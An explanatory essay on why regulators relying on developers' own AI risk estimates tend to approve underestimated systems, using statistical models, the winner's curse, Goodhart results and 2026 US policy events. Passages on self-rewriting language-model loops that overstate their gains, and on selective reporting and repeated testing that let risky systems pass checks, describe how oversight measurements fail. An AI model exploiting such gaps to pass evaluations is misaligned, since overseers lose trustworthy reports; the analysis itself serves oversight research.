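# Why regulators that rely on developers' risk estimates tend to approve underestimated AI systems, and how to correct for it

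## How AI deployments are approved and whose risk estimates are used

Under an approval regime, a company may not sell or use a product until a public authority has agreed that it is safe enough. Most countries regulate aircraft, medicines and medical devices this way, and some AI systems now need approval too. The authority seldom measures the danger itself, and mostly bases its decision on the results of tests that the company designed, paid for and carried out.

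Relying on developers' risk estimates to approve AI systems has a weakness even when everyone is honest, though dishonesty makes it worse. Every risk estimate is somewhat off, some too high and some too low. If a regulator approves every system whose estimated risk is below a limit, a system can qualify because it is safe or because its tests happened to understate its risk. Underestimates are therefore more common among approved systems than among all the systems that applied. How much this matters in practice depends first on who makes the estimates and whether those estimates affect approval.

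### From the developer's tests to the regulator's decision

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license the most capable AI models in the way aircraft are certified, defines approval regulation as requiring a firm to get a regulator's explicit approval before it can legally market a product or, in some cases, develop it. The approval is based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The American system for approving medicines grew out of a 1937 disaster recounted in the proposal. The drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after its own control laboratory had approved the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug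 Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, which gave the decision to a regulator but left the company to produce the evidence.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that reads chest X-rays and alerts doctors to a collapsed lung. The regulator wants to keep any system that misses more than 5% of cases off the market. The company tests its system on X-rays from 400 patients known to have a collapsed lung and counts 16 misses. It reports a miss rate of 4%, along with where the scans came from, what counted as a miss and which version of the software it used. The regulator's reviewers check whether the test was sound and perhaps ask for more data. Because the reported rate is below the 5% limit, they approve the system for this one use.

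The 4% is the *submitted risk estimate*, the risk that the developer reports to the regulator from its own assessment. The *true risk* is the rate at which the system misses collapsed lungs once hospitals are using it on their own patients and machines, which nobody can observe on the day of approval. Suppose it is 6%. The *estimation error*, which is the submitted estimate minus the true risk, is then minus two percentage points. It is negative because the developer underestimated the risk. The *approval threshold* is the highest estimated risk at which the regulator still approves a system, here 5%. Since the true risk is above the threshold, the regulator has made a *false approval*. Suppose a second company's system misses 24 of 400 test cases, or 6%, although its true rate is only 4%. If the regulator refuses this system, it makes a *false refusal*, because the true risk is below the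 threshold.

No one in this example has lied. Even if the 400 scans are a fair sample, a system with a true miss rate of 6% will pass the test nearly one time in four because of which scans the company happened to draw.

The limit applies to true risk and the threshold to estimated risk, so they can be different numbers. A regulator worried about false approvals can require an estimate of 3% or lower to keep true risk under 5%. This leads to more false refusals, which here leave hospitals without a useful tool. False approvals may come to light through the patients they harm, but false refusals almost never do, because nobody uses the refused system and so nobody learns how it would have performed.

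For frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, *Certified Safe* sets out a longer procedure. The regulator authorises training before it begins, based on a plan that includes estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. After training, the experiments are run and their results verified. If the model meets every requirement, it receives a "deployment card" with the conditions of lawful use. Unlike the regulator in the X-ray example, this one has a say in the evidence before anyone knows the results. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that, among other obstacles, it is hard to write a list of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready, and to devise experiments that reliably show that a model meets each one.

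### Regulators that already approve AI systems

The FDA is the clearest case of a regulator relying on developers' evidence. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Devices that are riskier or have no such predecessor need more extensive evidence. Either way, the manufacturer runs the studies and the FDA reviews them. If the FDA underestimated the risk of the older device, clearing a new device because it is equivalent repeats the error.

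California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars in steps, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and then for deployment. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The evidence again comes from the applicant. The manufacturer describes the roads and conditions the vehicle is designed for, reports on its own testing and certifies that the vehicle is safe to operate there. Because the permits come in steps, the state can consider a record of the company's cars on public roads before it approves deployment, while the FDA's reviewers often have no comparable record of real-world use when they make their decision.

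In the European Union, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on conformity assessment, in which a provider establishes that a system meets the legal requirements before putting it on the market. Smuha (2025) explains in *The European Union's AI Act* that the law treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is products such as medical devices, lifts and cars, or safety components of such products, that already needed a conformity assessment under older legislation. The second is stand-alone systems for listed uses in eight domains, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For many of the products, a "notified body", an outside organisation designated by a national authority, takes part in the assessment. Providers assess most of the stand-alone systems themselves. The main exception is biometrics, where a provider may need a notified body if it has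 not fully applied the official technical standards. A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though it falls within a listed domain, and so avoid most of the duties.

Smuha is sceptical of this design, arguing that it gives providers critical regulatory tasks without adequate oversight or redress. Under self-assessment, the applicant both estimates the risk and decides whether that estimate meets the threshold for approval.

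The original timetable applied these duties to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, as of December 2026, Europe has almost no record of how risky high-risk systems were in use after going through the procedure.

### Executive Order 14409

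No American statute requires approval for frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), executive order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the government helps to choose. Public release may come later still. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing,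 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This process differs from the X-ray case in ways that affect estimation error. Officials run their own tests, so the decisive number need not come from the developer. But the tests measure hacking skill rather than the risk a model poses in use, and the threshold determines which models get a closer look, not which may be sold. A model never becomes "covered" if the benchmark understates its hacking skill enough to put it below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, lists further gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the problems.

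Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, reported that phone calls from technology leaders helped to derail a first signing ceremony for the voluntary scheme. One objection, it reported, was that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The president signed twelve days later, after the draft's 90-day access window had been shortened. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which ended public access to them. By 1 July, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the department had given permission and Anthropic was expected to reactivate both. Between those dates, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with access approved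 customer by customer. OpenAI complied with a limited preview, and launched the model broadly on 9 July after the government had signalled its agreement.

Critics from opposite political camps call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation of its author's prediction, made when the order came out, that such a regime would emerge. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* explains that the system works without a legal duty because a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its product to export controls will take the next government request as an order. The law firm Ropes & Gray had described a gentler mechanism in a client alert on the order. Voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the expected standard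 of care, and a company that stays out risks informal pressure and damage to its reputation.

The White House rejects this description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official told CNBC in July that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. The same article cites two people who say the administration now decides who gets early access. An article in Just Security argues that a mandatory permit without backing in statute would quickly fail in court. That may be right, but it is also a reason to expect officials to make requests instead of rules, since a court has little to strike down when a company has agreed. The critics have the stronger case about the effect, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public later than planned because officials asked for a delay. Still, this is a rudimentary form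 of licensing, with no published standard for developers to meet and no formal refusal for them to appeal.

The framework itself has not cleared this up either. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by its August deadline, and *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration then declined to publish the framework. People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Officials reportedly also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. This should make the tests more accurate, since an early version may be less capable than the one the public gets, but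 it leaves little time to act on a bad result.

The framework's text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September and when Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on 13 October. Conner listed the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. The reviews went ahead anyway, and Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department manages them and that they had already included top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that the White House had asked officials at the department's AI centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Because the benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders know neither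 the threshold nor the scores, so they cannot check later whether the models that passed turned out worse than the tests had suggested.

### Approval, disclosure and the developer's own decision

Much AI regulation involves no approval. State laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but developers don't need an official's approval before a launch. This matters because the selection effect arises only where risk estimates influence which systems people end up using. If every developer had to publish an honest risk estimate and then deployed its system regardless of the result, some estimates would be too low and others too high. But underestimates would be no more common among deployed systems than among tested ones, because every tested system would be deployed.

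Whether a voluntary promise acts as a filter on AI launches depends on what happens after a bad result. Under a White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Hiring an auditor does not alone stop a launch, but Curi reports that administration officials expect audits and direct reporting to corporate boards to carry serious consequences under securities law. If they are right, a board that receives an alarming audit may hold a model back, and the audit would then act as a filter without a regulator's involvement.

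The most common filter, older and simpler than any of these, is the developer's own decision about whether to release a system. Several frontier developers have written policies that tie this decision to the results of their own tests. If the company in the X-ray example had measured a miss rate of 8%, it would have kept working on the system and applied only once a test came out well. The estimates that reach a regulator have therefore already passed a threshold that the developer set. Where no regulator exists, that threshold is the only one, and the developer that set it earns money when a product passes. Massengill's control laboratory was a filter of this kind, and the elixir passed its tests.

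## Why honest estimates still produce underestimated approvals

In the chest X-ray example, a system that misses 6% of collapsed lungs passes the 5% threshold nearly one time in four. Suppose many companies build systems with exactly this miss rate, and each tests its own on 400 fresh cases. The reported rates average 6% across all the companies but only about 4.5% among those that pass, because the companies that pass are the ones whose samples happened to contain easier scans.

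Approved systems' risks are underestimated on average even when applicants differ in true risk. If tests are honest and sound, the estimation errors for applicants with the same true risk average zero. The threshold removes the applicants with the highest estimates, so the errors of those that remain average less than zero. This happens at every level of true risk where some applicants pass and some fail, so the average estimation error among all approved systems, called the *selection bias*, is also less than zero.

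### From oil leases to approval thresholds

Oil companies ran into this problem in the 1960s. Ed Capen, who worked at Atlantic Refining, recalled in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that the company won virtually everything it bid on at one sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, then was short of money for a couple of years because it had bid too much. In 1971 Capen and two colleagues, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, published an explanation of the problem, which they named the *winner's curse*. Each bidder relies on its own experts' estimate of what a tract is worth. Even if these estimates are right on average, some are too high and others too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the estimates behind winning bids tend to be too high. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, supported this claim with a mathematical model and showed that it holds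 much more generally. The term now covers any case where people choose something because its estimate is favourable, and it then tends to turn out worse than estimated.

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) distinguishes between auction winners who lose money and those who merely earn less than they expected. The same distinction applies to approvals. If a system's estimated miss rate is 4% and its true rate is 4.8%, the system is worse than the regulator expected, but it is still within the 5% limit, so this is not a false approval.

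The evidence from the Gulf more strongly supports the claim that winning bidders were disappointed with their returns than the claim that they lost money. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which found that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value and that 62% of the leases were dry. Another team, using a different discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, calculated that the companies would have made a profit. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

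Thaler also describes a classroom experiment in which business students made sealed bids for jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid on average even though the group's estimates were too low. Likewise, an industry whose risk estimates are mostly too cautious can still produce a few that are too optimistic, and regulators are most likely to approve the systems with those estimates.

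Atlantic's early correction was too large. Campbell cut the bids by about 30%, the geologists lowered their estimated chances of success, and the geophysicists shrank the deposits they expected to find. None of them knew about the others' adjustments, and the company bought nothing. If a developer, its outside assessor and a regulator each add a safety margin without telling the others, they will likewise refuse safe systems.

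The curse also occurs outside auctions, when a single decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*). In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker is disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations.

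*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces this example and adds a short proof that the average disappointment can never be negative. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and the chosen option's estimate is at least as high. The chosen option cannot be worth more than the truly best one, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value.

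The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because estimation errors then determine the choice less often. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave this figure in a *Correction* to their paper, replacing the original 0.22, after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

A regulator usually compares each application with a fixed standard rather than choosing the best of several. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) argues that satisficers, who accept any option whose estimated value exceeds a threshold, will systematically overvalue what they accept, even without a rival bidder or a second option. A regulator instead accepts systems with low risk estimates, so approved systems tend to be riskier than estimated.

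Marks named this mechanism, but it was already known. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, credits 1970s corporate finance papers with noticing that forecasts for adopted projects look too optimistic because firms reject projects with low forecasts. Economists who studied Swedish transport investments later applied the same reasoning to public works. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator that cannot observe its real goal, so it sets a threshold on a substitute measure. The threshold selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the measure and the goal.

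The optimizer's curse can do less harm to someone choosing the best of several options than to a regulator, for two reasons. First, as Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse*, the option with the best estimate may well be the right choice even though its estimated value is too optimistic. A regulator, however, compares the estimate with a fixed limit, so an error in the estimate can change the decision. Second, Ben-Haim notes that errors shared by all the options weaken the curse because they leave the ranking unchanged. Shared errors can still change which systems meet a regulator's limit. If every developer uses the same flawed test and it halves all the risk estimates, more systems pass, and all of them look safer than they are.

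### How large the bias is

A small model gives the size of the effect. The risk in it might be the chance that a deployed system causes a serious accident within a year. Because this risk can differ between systems by factors of ten or a thousand, the model uses its base-10 logarithm. A value of −3 means a risk of one in a thousand, −4 means one in ten thousand, and a difference of 1 means a factor of ten.

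Assume the applicants' true log risks follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*. Each submitted estimate is the true log risk plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The regulator approves a system when its estimate is at or below the threshold *c*.

The estimates then follow a normal distribution too, with mean *m* and standard deviation S = √(t² + s²). Let z = (c − m)/S, the distance from the average estimate to the threshold in standard deviations. The height of the standard bell curve at z is φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and the area under the curve to the left of z is Φ(z). In this model, Φ(z) is also the share of applicants that the regulator approves.

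A system with an estimate well below the average usually got there partly by being safe and partly by being lucky. With normal distributions, luck accounts on average for a fixed share of the distance, s²/S², and real safety accounts for the remaining t²/S². The estimates of the approved systems lie on average S·φ(z)/Φ(z) below *m*, which is the standard result for a normal distribution cut off at z. Multiplying this distance by each share gives the two results that matter:

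Average amount by which true log risk exceeds the estimate = (s²/S)·φ(z)/Φ(z)

Average true log risk of approved systems = m − (t²/S)·φ(z)/Φ(z)

If *m* = −3 and *t* = *s* = 1, the typical applicant has a risk of one in a thousand, and a test is commonly off by a factor of ten. That is far more error than in the X-ray example, where the company could count the misses, but it is plausible for accidents too rare to show up in a test. If the regulator wants true risk to be at most one in ten thousand and sets the threshold at that level, *c* = −4, about 24% of applicants pass, and about 55% of those approvals are false. The approved applicants' estimated log risk averages −4.83, well below the limit, while their true log risk averages −3.92, slightly above it. The gap is 0.92, so true risk is typically about eight times what the developer reported.

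These logarithmic averages understate the problem, because a few very dangerous systems account for much of the harm. The ordinary average of true risk among the approved systems is about one in 1,700, almost six times the limit.

If the regulator tightens the threshold to *c* = −5 but keeps its limit for true risk at −4, only 8% of applicants pass. The gap grows to 1.32, a factor of about 21, but the average true log risk falls to −4.32. The stricter threshold makes approved systems safer and their estimates more biased, because passing it takes both more real safety and more luck. A regulator that compared outcomes with estimates before and after the change might conclude that honest developers had started to cheat.

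With the stricter threshold, false approvals drop to about a third of all approvals, but the regulator refuses about two-thirds of the applicants whose true risk is within the limit, up from about a third. Rasmusen's model shows when such caution makes sense. In the model, which also assumes independent errors, a manager replaces a known method only if a new one looks better. In one example, the existing method is worth 100, new methods are worth 90 on average, and both the true values and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 15. The manager should then adopt a new method only if it looks worth at least 110. The same formula gives a threshold of exactly −5 in the AI example. An applicant that reports −5 has an expected true log risk of −4, so −5 is the highest estimate at which the regulator can expect a system to meet the limit.

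More accurate tests reduce the bias without this drawback. The table shows how the results change with the threshold and with the standard deviation of the error, again with *m* = −3 and *t* = 1.

| Threshold *c* | Error *s* | Share approved | Typical factor by which true risk exceeds the estimate | Average true log risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.5 | 19% | 2 | −4.29 |
| −4 | 1 | 24% | 8 | −3.92 |
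| −4 | 1.5 | 29% | 30 | −3.66 |
| −5 | 1 | 8% | 21 | −4.32 |

Halving the error from 1 to 0.5 makes approved systems about as safe as making the threshold ten times stricter would, and the regulator approves more than twice as many systems.

Noisy tests make dangerous systems more likely to be approved. A system with a true log risk of −3 can pass a threshold of −4 only if its test understates the risk at least tenfold. The chance of this is 2.3% if the test error *s* is 0.5, and 25% if *s* is 1.5. For a safe system, with a true log risk of −5, the same increase in error lowers the chance of passing from 98% to 75%. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer accurate tests if their system is safe and noisy ones if it is dangerous, even if they would never misreport a result.

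The numbers depend on the assumption of normal distributions, but the direction of the bias does not. Rasmusen points out that a single favourable estimate need not be too optimistic if the true values have an unusual distribution. Suppose true log risks are spread evenly between −6 and −2 and no test is off by more than half a unit. A report of −4 is then as likely to be too high as too low, and needs no correction. Across all the systems reported at or below the threshold, however, the estimates are still too low on average, because systems whose true risk is below the threshold are rejected only if their risk is overestimated, while those above it are approved only if their risk is underestimated.

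### The same bias in self-improving language models

Nobody can check the model against true risk on the day of approval, but researchers can run a similar selection process in the laboratory and then measure what it selected. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model is shown some of its failures and proposes four new versions of the instructions. The loop keeps the best-scoring version if it beats the current one on a small set of test questions, so the current version's score serves as an approval threshold. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 questions not used in selection, which gave a good estimate of true performance.

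After the first round, most proposed rewrites did harm, and only 4% to 39%, depending on the model and task, improved on the version they would replace. In a study whose design Hu and Tang fixed in advance, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop selected on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. In another experiment, a newer model started from instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, scores on the selection questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but performance on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

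Hu and Tang calculate that if a proposal's true effect is one standard error below zero and the loop accepts it anyway, its score is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. The same calculation applies to a system with a true log risk of −3 that passes an approval threshold of −4 when *s* = 1. Its true log risk is on average 1.53 higher than its developer's estimate, so its true risk is typically about 34 times what the developer reported.

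Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs none beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better. Scoring the starting and current versions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection did more to correct the reported gains. This removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The experiments used fairly small models and tasks that a program can mark, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to safety tests. But they show that gains can be greatly overstated even when no developer has a motive to exaggerate.

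### Unbiased estimates and calibrated estimates

The selection bias disappears if the estimates contain no error or if the decision does not depend on them, as under a rule that only requires developers to publish their estimates. It also disappears if the estimates are *calibrated*, which means that the average true risk of all systems with a given estimate equals that estimate. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

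An estimate can be *unbiased* without being calibrated. It is unbiased if repeated tests of the same system would give the right answer on average. The estimates in the model are unbiased because their errors have a mean of zero whatever the true risk. But they are not calibrated, because systems with an estimated log risk of −5 have an average true log risk of −4, and systems with an estimate of −1 have an average of −2. So even if a developer truthfully tells a regulator that its test is unbiased, the regulator can be wrong to take a favourable result at face value.

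Estimates that contain error cannot be both unbiased and calibrated. Unbiased estimates vary more than the true risks because they include error on top of all the variation in true risk. Calibrated estimates vary less than the true risks because systems with the same estimate still differ in how risky they are. To calibrate the estimates in the model, a regulator would have to move each one halfway toward the average of −3, a correction known as shrinkage. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, but Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker would get the necessary probabilities. A regulator of new AI systems has few past cases from which to learn how risky the typical applicant is.

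If the estimates are calibrated at every value, they are also right on average for all the values below a threshold, wherever the regulator puts it. Calibration does not prevent individual mistakes. Some systems with a calibrated estimate of −4.2 will still have a true log risk of −3, and their approvals will be false. But the regulator can choose its threshold knowing that the approved systems will be, on average, as safe as their estimates suggest.

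In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study organisations that fit a statistical model to past data, then use it both to choose a policy and to predict the policy's benefit. They prove that the predicted benefit can be far too high even if the model is accurate, stable, well-calibrated and of the right general form, the data come from a randomised trial, and the analysts use separate data for separate steps. This is probably because "well-calibrated" usually describes a model's predictions across the whole population. A well-calibrated model can still be too optimistic about the choices that its errors made attractive. A regulator needs a stricter kind of calibration, one that holds for the number that decides the application, among the systems that apply.

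### Extremely low estimates

In the normal model, each drop of 1 in the estimate lowers the expected true log risk by 0.5, however low the estimate already is. This pattern depends on large errors being rare, and a few badly faulty tests are enough to break it.

Suppose that 95% of tests work as before, with an error of standard deviation 1, but 5% have a hidden fault that raises it to 5. Perhaps the company tested the wrong version, or a software bug discarded the failures. An estimate of −5 then implies an expected true log risk of about −3.97, almost the same as if every test were sound. For an estimate of −6, the expected value is −4.36. But for an estimate of −8, a reported risk of one in a hundred million, it rises to −3.60. The regulator should therefore worry more about this system than about one with a reported risk a thousand times higher. Faulty tests are much more likely than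 sound ones to produce an estimate as low as −8, so the chance that this test is faulty is about 82%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They study language models trained on a reward that equals true usefulness plus an error, including the case where only outputs above a certain reward are kept. The result depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the error has a heavy tail and true usefulness has a sufficiently lighter one, the average usefulness of the kept outputs returns to the average of all outputs as the threshold becomes more extreme, because nearly everything that passes does so through a huge error. If extreme errors are rare enough and usefulness has no upper bound, stricter thresholds keep selecting better outputs. In the equivalent of the heavy-tailed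 case, a regulator with an extremely strict threshold would approve systems that are no safer on average than the applicants as a whole.

Statisticians have known the underlying principle since the 1970s. Hayashi (2020) explains in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* that with normal distributions, the best guess is a weighted average of earlier beliefs and the new observation, so an extreme observation pulls the guess toward it. If the observation comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, it has almost no effect on a correctly calculated guess once it is extreme enough.

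Kwa and colleagues' proofs about thresholds assume that errors are independent of true values, which they say seems not to hold in practice. When errors are not independent, outcomes can be worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the true goal is at its minimum when the measure is at its maximum. If an approval regime had errors of this kind, it would do best to refuse the most impressive applications.

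It is still unclear whether the errors in AI safety tests have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, were consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors were light-tailed too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a reason to expect heavy tails in some deployed systems. A recommendation system on a social network changes what its users do, and their behaviour in turn changes what it recommends. This feedback might occasionally make a system perform very differently in use than it did in testing.

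For the lowest estimates of all, the commonest source of very large errors may be the reasoning that connects the evidence to the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that a decision-maker needs is

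P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe if it is. The second term alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Ord and colleagues say one in a thousand is probably too low for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range undercounts flawed papers, because many are never retracted.

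Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but their clearest example of a flawed argument comes from an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the state of New York. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. A key analysis in the safety report used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Even if each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far more than the risk it was meant to bound. The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems.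 The collider had been running for five years when two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed that the argument did not support its conclusion. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held.

Below a certain point, a lower risk estimate provides no more assurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analysed the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to make that figure more reassuring than one in a billion.

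One objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. They reply that an estimate this close to zero can fall almost no further, so nearly any correction raises it. Approval adds a further asymmetry because a flawed argument that exaggerates the risk leads to a refusal. The flawed arguments behind approved systems will therefore mostly be ones that understate the risk.

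The proposed remedy is to rely on several independent arguments. The analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three. The first was that any such black holes would decay. The second was that black holes stable enough to last could probably not shed their electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. The third, based on the survival of dense stars, was that even stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly to matter. The estimate fails only if all three arguments fail. A regulator can ask an AI developer for similar evidence, for instance that a model lacks a dangerous skill and, separately, that its safeguards would stop people from using the skill if it had one. Two lines of evidence that depend on the same test would not be independent.

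The possibility of a flawed argument matters more when the estimated risk is small. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. For the X-ray system, with its limit of 5%, the number of scans is a far bigger concern than a flaw in the argument. But if a developer puts the chance that a model will help to cause a mass-casualty attack at one in a million, the chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake is probably much larger than that.

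## How developers' choices about testing and submission add to the bias

In the normal model, every developer tests its system once, reports the result and applies. Real developers choose which systems to submit, how many tests to run, when to stop testing, which results to report and how hard to look for danger. Any of these choices can lower the submitted estimate, even if every figure in the application is true.

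Suppose the company whose X-ray system missed 24 of 400 cases tests it on another 400, counts 16 misses and reports only the second test. Everything it submits is true, whereas reporting 16 misses for the first test would be a lie. Reporting only the second test is *strategic misrepresentation*, meaning a deliberately biased estimate submitted to win approval, if the company retested just to get a better result. But its engineers may have honestly suspected labelling errors in the first set of scans, and the regulator would receive the same application in both cases. Even honest engineers look harder for faults in a test after a bad result than after a good one, so they will discard more unfavourable tests than favourable ones.

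### Repeated tests

Suppose a system has a true log risk of −3, the approval threshold is −4, and the test error has a standard deviation of 1. The system passes a single test 16% of the time, but it passes at least one of five independent tests 58% of the time (1 − 0.84⁵). If every applicant in the normal model can run up to five tests and submit any one that passes, the share of systems approved rises from 24% to 55%, and false approvals rise from 55% to 71% of all approvals.

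Running five tests would help if the regulator saw all five results and averaged them. This system would then pass only 1.3% of the time, because the average is much more accurate than a single test.

A developer does less damage by choosing when to stop testing than by choosing which results to report. Suppose the developer must average all its tests so far, but may apply as soon as that average reaches −4. Even with no limit on the number of tests, the system passes only about 20% of the time, because early bad results stay in the average. Requiring developers to count every test therefore gives the regulator most of the protection it needs, even if it cannot fix the number of tests in advance.

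These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. But repeated tests of an AI model often share questions and methods. If half the variance in the error is common to all five tests, the chance of at least one pass falls from 58% to 41%. A regulator could also compensate with a stricter threshold. To bring the chance back to 16% with five independent tests, it would need a threshold of about −4.8, nearly seven times stricter. But it would have to know how many tests the developer ran, and a developer that ran only one would face the same strict limit.

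### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented AI example concerns performance rather than risk. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the models' scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions there and made public only the one they preferred. They traced 27 private versions to Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. According to the paper's conference version, the developer that tested 27 versions then released one that took second place.

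Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, without telling the site's operators, to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. But a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

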